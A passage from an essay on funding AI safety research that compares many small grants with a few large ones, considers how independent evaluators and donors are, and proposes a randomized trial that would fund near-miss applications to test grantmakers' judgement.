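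The schemes that new donors might use have some of the same evaluators and funders. Zvi Mowshowitz evaluates for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn is a major funder of both. Lightcone Commons lets donors bring their own evaluators, which could add new perspectives. But evaluators see one another's rankings by default, so newcomers may follow better-known evaluators. The platform could reduce this by hiding the rankings until each evaluator has submitted a first version.

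Independent judgement also doesn't protect grantees if all the donors' fortunes depend on AI. Chen asked how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are guesses, but even a 10% chance would give a grantee with a three-year plan reason to want a donor whose money came from outside AI.

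### Many small grants or a few large ones

The Long-Term Future Fund is the field's best example of making many small grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16m in 327 grants, or about $37,000 each, according to the fund's report by Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues. It accepted 37.4% of applications and usually answered in about a month. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8m, roughly 48 times as large.

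Whether many small grants do better than one large one depends on how often a small grant leads to a great success. If each small grant has an independent 1% chance, 48 of them have a 38% chance of producing at least one. A single $1.8m grant would need a 38% chance to match that. If the chance for a small grant is 0.1%, the large one needs only about 5%. Nobody knows the true rate in AI safety, and a few dozen grants would be too few to estimate it.

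Evidence from universities favours smaller grants. In 2013 the ecologists Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie found that Canadian scientists with larger grants had somewhat more total impact but less per dollar. But a Canadian professor already has a salary and a laboratory, while a safety researcher may need the grant to pay rent. Splitting money into 48 grants of $37,000 also wouldn't give any one team enough to buy the computing it needs to train and study a large model.

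Grantmakers' time limits the approach too. To give away $1bn in grants of $37,000, Coefficient would have to make about 27,000 a year, or more than one every working day for each of its 70 staff. Only a funder that delegates the choice of grantees, as Coefficient does when it gives BlueDot Impact money for small grants, could work this way. Starting small and paying more after good results takes less staff time, and it avoids committing millions on a first impression. But it leaves more of the decision to the renewal, when the funder already knows the grantee and may find it hard to say no.

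### A trial with near misses

A funder could test its own judgement by giving money to a random share of the applications just below its bar. It would rank applications as usual and fund those above the bar. It would then take the next group, remove any project that someone thought might do serious harm, and fund half of the rest by lot. Applicants would agree at the start that the funder could contact them two years later whatever happened.

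The outcome should cover everything each applicant produced in the two years, because many of those refused will have done something else worthwhile. Three specialists who don't know which applicants received money could rate this work from 0 to 10, giving 0 to people who produced nothing. The funder could also record whether the project happened and whether the person still worked in the field. It should record later grants but not count them as success.

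If $d$ is the difference the trial should detect, in standard deviations of true quality, and $R$ is the share of the variation in the average rating that reflects true quality, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

$$n=\frac{15.7}{R\,d^2}$$

Three raters would give $R=0.5$ if they agreed as well as the Norwegian reviewers, whose best-known average is about 25% each. Detecting a fairly large difference of half a standard deviation would then take 126 people in each group, or about 150 if the funder loses touch with 15% of them. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, 150 grants would cost about $5.6m, roughly half a percent of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. The money would not be wasted, since the projects came close to getting it anyway.

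One funder of small grants could not find the trial's 300 near misses in a single round. The Long-Term Future Fund's figures imply that it seriously considered and then refused about 245 applications a year. If a third of those were near misses, there would be about 80, and adding grantmaking.ai's 58 endorsed but apparently unfunded projects would bring the total to about 140. Two such funders together would need a little over two years to fill the trial. Lightcone Commons already collects applications from several sources and could run the trial for all of them.

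If refused applicants found money elsewhere, the effect of the grants would be harder to detect. If 30% did, and the money helped them as much as a grant would have, the difference between the groups would shrink by 30% and the trial would need about twice as many people. The funder should still compare everyone by the result of the original draw, because leaving out those who found other money would remove some of the best projects from the refused group and make the grants look more useful than they were.

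The funder could also compare the winners of the draw with projects just above the bar, which were funded in the usual way. If both groups did equally well, the funder would have little reason to spend time on close decisions. But any difference is likely to be small, and detecting one of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 785 projects in each group. A trial of 300 could show that funding makes a difference to projects that just missed the bar, without showing whether the bar is in the right place.

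The trial would partly test Favaloro's impression that few excellent projects go unfunded, because an excellent project among the near misses would have a chance to succeed. It would not cover people who never applied. To reach them, a funder could list qualified researchers whom no grantmaker knows, invite a random half of them to propose a project, and count the good proposals.
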